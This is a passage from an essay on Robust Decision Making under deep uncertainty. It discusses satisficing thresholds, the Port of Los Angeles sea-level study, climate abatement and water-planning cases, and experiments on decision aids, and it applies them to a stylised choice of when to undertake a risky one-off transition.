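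In a 2025 article on decision-making by institutions, Thorstad classes RDM as a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do, rather than a criterion of rightness, which defines what makes an action right. Thorstad considers it a heuristic for institutions because it deliberately leaves out some information and focuses on how people build and revise the problem. It suits bodies that deliberate collectively, can do a lot of analysis and have to explain their decisions. On this reading, RDM does not conflict with Broome in principle. A government could believe that the right policy is the one with the highest expected value and still find that mapping failures is the more reliable way to look for it.

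### Good enough or best?

Writers on RDM often recommend *satisficing*, or looking for a policy that is good enough in many futures rather than the best in some. Mogensen and Thorstad defend this with an analogy to voting, in which each probability assignment that the evidence allows is a voter. Satisficing corresponds to approval voting, where each voter supports every policy it finds acceptable, while Starr's domain criterion corresponds to plurality voting, where each voter supports only its favourite.

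Plurality voting can split support between similar options. In one example, 60 percent of voters prefer a mix of carbon taxes and subsidies to a tax alone, so the mix wins. If a second, slightly different mix joins the ballot and those voters divide equally between the two, the tax wins with 40 percent, even though no voter likes it more than before.

The same thing happens with the four delays if each of the 16 futures counts as one vote. This simplifies the argument, and equal votes are open to the earlier objection about hidden probabilities. When the only options are going now and waiting five years, the five-year delay wins by nine votes to seven. Adding the longer delays of 20 and 50 years takes seven votes from the five-year delay, so going now wins with seven.

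Approval voting avoids the problem only if the standard for approval stays the same when the list of options changes. A standard based on regret does not, as the earlier example of the eight-year wait showed. A new option can even change how two existing ones compare. If the only options are going now and waiting five years, each has a regret of at most 5 points in 14 futures, so they tie. Adding the 20-year delay makes going now acceptable in 12 futures and the five-year delay in 11. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed threshold because they think protection against spoilers matters much more than RAND's concern about hindsight.

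A fixed threshold has its own difficulty, because someone has to set it. Here is how many of the 16 futures meet three possible floors for the chance of safe arrival:

| Policy | At least 70% | At least 80% | At least 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go now | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Wait 5 years | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| Wait 20 years | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| Wait 50 years | 8 | 6 | 4 |

Going now wins easily with a floor of 80 percent and comes last with a floor of 85. It meets the 80 percent floor only because the example sets today's transition risk at 20 percent. An analyst who chose the floor after seeing the results could choose the winner, so people should agree on a floor and their reasons for it before anyone runs the model.

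Mogensen and Thorstad admit that the voting argument is also incomplete, because approval voting may be better than plurality voting but worse than some other method that needs no threshold. They regard this as the strongest obstacle to justifying satisficing for long-term policy. Lempert and Collins compared robust, optimising and precautionary rules on a different problem in 2007, but comparisons of this kind cannot show which rule is right in general.

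Mogensen and Thorstad do suggest a more modest use of satisficing, in which any acceptable policy must meet a minimum standard and other reasons decide among those that do. If the standard is at least a 70 percent chance of safe arrival, going now, waiting five years and the review plan all meet it in all 16 futures. The five-year delay can be dropped because the review plan is never worse. Decision makers then choose between going now, which gives an 80 percent chance in every future, and the review plan, which gives between 73 and 95 percent depending on the hazard and the rate of progress.

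## Evidence from climate, infrastructure and experiments on decision makers

The running example shows how the method works, but its numbers are invented, so it cannot show whether the method helps with real decisions. The closest evidence comes from studies of climate policy and infrastructure in which people had to choose between acting now and later. None of these studies concerns a one-off transition, but in each, waiting can turn out to be a mistake.

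### Whether a port should harden its terminals at the next upgrade

The Port of Los Angeles has twenty container terminals, and major upgrades to each are decades apart. Protecting a terminal against flooding costs much less during an upgrade than at any other time. If the port skips this work and the sea then rises quickly, the port may have to replace the terminal early. *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions* (Lempert, Sriver and Keller, 2012) looks for the futures in which the port would regret not protecting a terminal during a 2020 upgrade.

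Their model combines gradual sea-level rise, a possible sudden acceleration from melting ice, and hourly variation around the yearly average. It calculates the first year in which the chance of flooding exceeds what the port would tolerate. The port then has to rebuild, and loses whatever value the old terminal had left. Leaving the terminal unprotected counts as a failure if this expected loss, discounted at 5 percent a year, exceeds the cost of hardening, which the analysts set at 1 percent of the cost of the upgrade.

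They drew 500 futures with a Latin hypercube, varying five poorly understood inputs: the start and speed of the acceleration in sea-level rise, the spread of hourly water levels, the life of the terminal, and the flood risk the port would accept. For the better-understood part of sea-level rise, they fitted a probability distribution to past observations and averaged over 700 equally likely versions of it in every future.

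Leaving the terminal unprotected failed in 173 of the 500 futures. Running PRIM on partly rotated axes gave a box with three conditions:

- The acceleration adds at least 14 millimetres a year if it starts in 2010, and another 0.3 millimetres for each year it starts later.
- The terminal stays in use for more than 50 years.
- The spread of hourly water levels grows by more than about 3 percent.

The box contains 113 futures, of which 109 are failures, so its density is 96 percent. Its coverage is 63 percent. The level of flood risk the port would accept made little difference, which helped because the port had no experience of such flooding from which to estimate that level.

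Lempert and colleagues then calculated that the three conditions would have to be about 7 percent likely to occur together for hardening to be worth its cost on average. The first condition had a probability of 14 to 16 percent under two sets of sea-level projections, so the other two would each have to be at least about 67 percent likely. But the port had never kept a terminal for more than 50 years, and the third condition was at the high end of the scientific evidence. The analysts concluded that the port could reasonably decide not to harden.

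This calculation multiplies the three probabilities, which treats the conditions as independent. If rapid warming melts ice faster and makes storms worse, the probability of the combination is higher than the product.

The port study also gives a practical reason not to read a share of futures as a probability. The box contains 23 percent of the 500 futures. Anyone who treated this share as the box's probability would find it far above 7 percent and recommend hardening, but the analysts concluded the opposite from the evidence.

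They repeated the analysis for three other facilities:

| Facility | Height above mean sea level | Assumed hardening cost (share of upgrade) | Coverage / density | Probability needed for hardening to pay | Probability of the sea-level condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tops of terminals | 3.7 m | 0.1% | 40% / 68% | 11% | 14–16% |
| Undersides of terminals | 2.8 m | 1% | 63% / 96% | 7% | 14–16% |
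| Berths 206–209 | 2.3 m | 5% | 64% / 99% | 10% | 13–16% |
| Alameda and Harry Bridges crossing | 1.9 m | 25% | 78% / 91% | 14% | 34–35% |

The port estimated the hardening cost at about 25 percent for all four, so only the crossing merited serious consideration. Hardening the others would have to become 5 to 250 times cheaper. At the crossing, the lifetime must exceed 30 years, but this condition excludes almost nothing because 30 years is the bottom of the range tested. The decision there depends mainly on whether the spread of hourly water levels will grow by about 2 percent. Hardening pays if the port thinks the chance of that growth is at least about 40 percent.

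A conventional analysis would have given the port the same advice about the terminal undersides. In a journal version with the same title, Sriver, Lempert and colleagues (2018) report that, with a single set of best-estimate probabilities, hardening has at most a 16 percent chance of paying for itself, even if the terminal lasts 100 years. The chance is under 1 percent if the terminal lasts less than about 50 years.

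Sriver and colleagues argue that RDM still has an advantage because it shows that the decision depends on the weakest evidence, about ice and storms, whereas the conventional analysis merges strong and weak evidence into one distribution. They also note that RDM takes more steps, more judgement and usually more computing, though the 500 runs here took only a few minutes on a laptop. The port study is therefore good evidence that a map can explain a decision, but not that the map led to a better one. Neither version reports what the port went on to do.

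### Whether to cut emissions now

In climate policy, waiting does a different kind of harm because carbon dioxide accumulates. *Robust abatement pathways to tolerable climate futures require immediate global action* (Lamontagne, Reed and colleagues, 2019) used an improved version of DICE, a model that links the world economy to the climate, to separate the effects of policy choices from those of uncertainties about people and the climate. According to Future Hindsight's *Achieving Tolerable Climate*, the study covered 5.2 million futures.

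A future counted as tolerable if warming stayed within 2°C by 2100. Truthdig's *New Study Calls for ‘Immediate Action’ on Climate Crisis* quotes the main result that, without a rapid increase in emission cuts, failure is almost certain over a very wide range of climate sensitivities (how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide). Even rapid cuts did not guarantee success. According to Future Hindsight, the world would have to reach net zero emissions by 2030 to have at least an even chance of a tolerable climate and economy.

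Lamontagne and colleagues also found that aggressive early cuts would be very expensive and would hardly affect near-term warming, even though the warming that future generations experience would depend mostly on them. This makes delay tempting. A government that judged its policy by the temperature a decade later would see almost no difference between acting and waiting.

The failure criterion needs some care. *Few pathways to an acceptable climate future without immediate action* (2019), a Tufts University press release about the study, mentions that in some scenarios the chance of a tolerable future may already be gone. Like most failures under the 85 percent floor in the running example, those scenarios cannot help anyone choose between policies. The more useful finding concerns futures where the outcome depends on how fast emissions are cut.

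Lamontagne says in the press release that "uncertainty can be a solid reason to take immediate action". This is right for emissions, because a society can relax cuts that prove too deep but cannot easily remove carbon it has already emitted. For a risky transition, acting immediately means taking the step that nobody can undo, so the same argument can support waiting.

### Policies that contain their own stopping rules

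In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) asked whether governments should subsidize low-emission technology in addition to taxing carbon. Their model simulates energy users who choose among high-, medium- and low-emission technologies. The users differ in how they weigh cost against performance, and they learn about a new technology from others who have tried it. The technology may become cheaper as more people use it.

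Each of the 1,611 futures had to match energy market shares and emissions in 1995. No technology could grow from 1 to 50 percent of the market in less than 20 years, which would be faster than any energy technology had spread before. Even with these limits, yearly carbon emissions during the century ranged from about one billion tons to more than 30 billion.

The analysts judged each policy by its regret. The tax alone did best where costs fell little with use and users learned little from each other. Combining it with a subsidy did better where users' preferences varied and at least one of those two effects was strong. A subsidy without a tax was never a viable response. A probability of about one third that the effects were important was enough to favour the combination.

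Both instruments followed rules set in advance. The tax started at $100 a ton and rose by 5 percent a year, but returned to its starting level if the world economy stopped growing. The subsidy ended permanently once low-emission technologies had half the market, or if they had not reached a fifth of it after 15 years. A delay policy could similarly end when the transition risk has fallen far enough, or if it has barely fallen after a fixed time. However, transition risk is much harder to measure than market share.

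The Californian water agency's managers asked more directly which investments they should make immediately and which could wait. They counted the existing plan as a failure if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 percent above the original best estimate. Lempert and colleagues report that making all the proposed improvements at once would have removed almost every failure, but would have been harder to carry out. The agency chose to expand water recycling and the storage of surplus water early, and to leave other measures to its five-yearly reviews.

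According to the same account, written by the people who did the work, the analysis helped the agency win support even from ratepayers who doubted climate change, and many other water agencies have since begun to use RDM. Wider use shows that agencies find the method helpful, but they could find it helpful without making better decisions.

A larger study for the US Bureau of Reclamation tested management of the Colorado River in more than 24,000 futures. Lempert explains that the analysts grouped these futures by how strong a response each would require, from current management to a transformation of the system. They plotted the groups against the river's long-term average flow and its driest eight-year period. Water managers can measure both, so they can see which group the river is moving towards.

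### When the robust choice differs from the optimum

The robust and conventional analyses agreed on the port, but this is not always so. In 2007, Lempert and Collins used a simulated lake to study when the two approaches diverge. A town benefits from releasing pollution into the lake, but above some unknown level the lake fills with algae and may not recover. Lempert and Collins compared the strategy with the highest expected value, a precautionary strategy, and three versions of robustness. They defined robustness as giving up some performance to depend less on assumptions, as getting acceptable results in many futures, and as keeping options open.

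All three versions led to similar strategies. Lempert and Collins found that a robust strategy could be preferable to the optimum when the uncertainty was deep enough and the range of available policies was rich enough. Uncertainty matters because a planner who knows roughly where the threshold lies can safely go close to it, so a wide margin would only waste benefits. The range of policies matters because a planner who must either pollute heavily or not at all can hedge only by giving up all the benefits of polluting.

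Eker and Kwakkel (2018), in *Including robustness considerations in the search phase of Many-Objective Robust Decision Making*, used a version of the same lake problem to examine how analysts find candidate policies. Analysts usually optimise policies for one reference future and test their robustness afterwards, which can miss a policy that is slightly worse in that future but much better across the others. Eker and Kwakkel instead searched under several contrasting futures and found more robust policies and a wider variety of trade-offs.

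The depth of uncertainty has a similar effect in the running example. For delays of 0, 5, 20 and 50 years, with a very large V and equal weight on each rate of progress, minimax regret and expected value would give the same delay if society knew the background hazard was 0.1, 0.3 or 2 percent. At 1 percent they would give different delays, but the minimax regret delay would lower the expected chance of safe arrival by only 0.3 percentage points.

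The disagreement matters more when the hazard is unknown. Under the earlier weights of 40, 40, 15 and 5 percent, choosing the robust five-year delay over the 20-year one lowers the expected chance of safe arrival by about 1.2 percentage points but makes the largest regret much smaller. A decision maker who trusts those probabilities should choose the 20-year delay, but has reason to choose the five-year delay if they think the higher hazards could be much more likely.

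### Whether people decide better with such maps

These studies test policies inside models. Very few experiments have examined whether the results help the people who read them.

Parker and colleagues ran two behavioural experiments and interviewed experts. The experiments concerned the rotated axes that the port study used, which can make a box both more accurate and simpler to describe. Users preferred the rotated version, but mainly when it combined conceptually similar inputs. The port study's rotation combined the speed of the acceleration with its starting date, which belong together naturally. Users would probably find a weighted sum of the background hazard and the value of a successful transition much harder to accept.

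In the interviews, experts found scenarios written in the traditional way easier to understand and more useful for deciding what a study should cover. They thought the computer-derived scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for understanding trade-offs and choosing between them. An analyst might therefore start with traditional scenarios and use scenario discovery later. However, the study measured what people preferred and found useful, which may differ from what leads them to good decisions.

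A 2017 experiment by Gong and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions. As Lempert summarises it, participants managed a fishery with several goals and considerable uncertainty, using a decision aid that presented either scenarios or forecasts. They chose from a large set of options, some of them adaptive. Only a quarter of the options were close to the best available trade-offs, and only 5 percent were robust to the worst cases. Participants who saw scenarios chose robust strategies more often and paid more attention to bad outcomes than those who saw forecasts.

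This is the most favourable evidence for the method, but the study compared scenarios with forecasts, so it does not show what a map of failures adds for someone who already has a robust recommendation. It also treats choosing a robust strategy as a success, while a critic who favours expected value could say that people gave too much weight to unlikely disasters. Lempert, who helped develop RDM, co-authored both this study and the one by Parker and colleagues, so independent replications would be valuable.

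In a more direct test, experimenters could give one group a robust date for a simulated transition and another group the same date with a map of where it fails. Both groups would then revise the policy, and the experimenters would score the revisions in futures that neither group had seen. This would show whether maps lead people to better policies within the model, but not whether the model was right.

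Mogensen and Thorstad observe that the studies by Parker, Gong and their colleagues examine how people use and perceive the tools today and, understandably, do not follow the long-run results. But RDM is recommended for decisions whose effects unfold over very long periods, so the evidence needed to justify it by how well it works in practice does not yet exist.

They consider two replies. The first is that traditional methods have a poor record under deep uncertainty, but this does not favour RDM over other existing methods or ones not yet invented. The second is that what we know about human psychology and about these problems suggests that this kind of approach should do well. They answer that we know very little about which procedures succeed over long periods, and that if we knew more, we would not be so deeply uncertain. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing has to rest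 mainly on whether its principles seem reasonable, though they leave open the possibility of indirect evidence.

The outcome of a one-off transition would be weak evidence of whether society had chosen the better policy. In the reference case, the chance of safe arrival is 87 percent after a 20-year wait and 80 percent if society goes now, so a single success would be almost equally likely under either policy. An ordinary statistical test would need about 400 transitions under each policy to detect this difference reliably. Experiments can still show whether people understand a map, notice failures they had missed and design better policies in a simulation, which is useful to know before relying on the tool.

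### What carries over to a one-off transition

The port's method of comparing evidence with a threshold also works well here. With a very large V and equal weights on the 16 combinations of h and r, going now is better than waiting 20 years if the probability that the hazard is at least 1 percent exceeds about one third.

This threshold is approximate because it averages over the futures on each side of the line. It would be 51 percent if every future with a hazard of at least 1 percent had a hazard of exactly 1 percent, and 25 percent if they all had a hazard of 2 percent. Sriver and colleagues similarly note that the port's 7 percent threshold would be higher if the most extreme futures in the box were less likely than the others. An analyst should therefore report the threshold as a range.

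The port could compare the threshold with about eight decades of local tide records and with physical limits on how fast ice can reach the sea. Even so, its decision depended on the parts of the problem with the least data. A society considering a delay has no record of the catastrophe it fears and no comparable physical limit on the hazard.

The water agency can correct its plan every five years, and policymakers can also adjust climate policy over time. *Adaptive mitigation strategies* (Marangoni, 2021) used DICE to compare emission cuts that adjust to observed warming with cuts that follow a fixed schedule. A society that postpones a transition can likewise reconsider every year, but only until it makes the transition. After that, it cannot use what it learns to choose a better date.

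The port's twenty terminals all stand in the same harbour, so an error about sea level would affect them together and would not average out. The port is protected because its losses are limited, whereas those of a failed transition are not. In the worst futures, leaving a terminal unprotected cost about 20 times as much as hardening it, or about a fifth of the price of one upgrade.

Reversibility changes the argument most. In the delay model, going now is final, while a decision to wait can be reversed the following year if no catastrophe has occurred. This makes a short wait a hedge with little downside. Across the 16 futures, waiting one year lowers the chance of safe arrival by at most 1.4 percentage points, whereas going now can lower it by as much as 15 points compared with the best of the four delays.

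But the same argument applies again a year later, and every year after that. If the hazard is 2 percent a year and progress is slow, 20 such decisions lower the chance of safe arrival from 80 to 56 percent, although each one seems to make little difference. Climate policy has the same problem, because people who postpone emission cuts will see little of the resulting warming themselves. A society that delays a transition one year at a time therefore needs to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop delaying.
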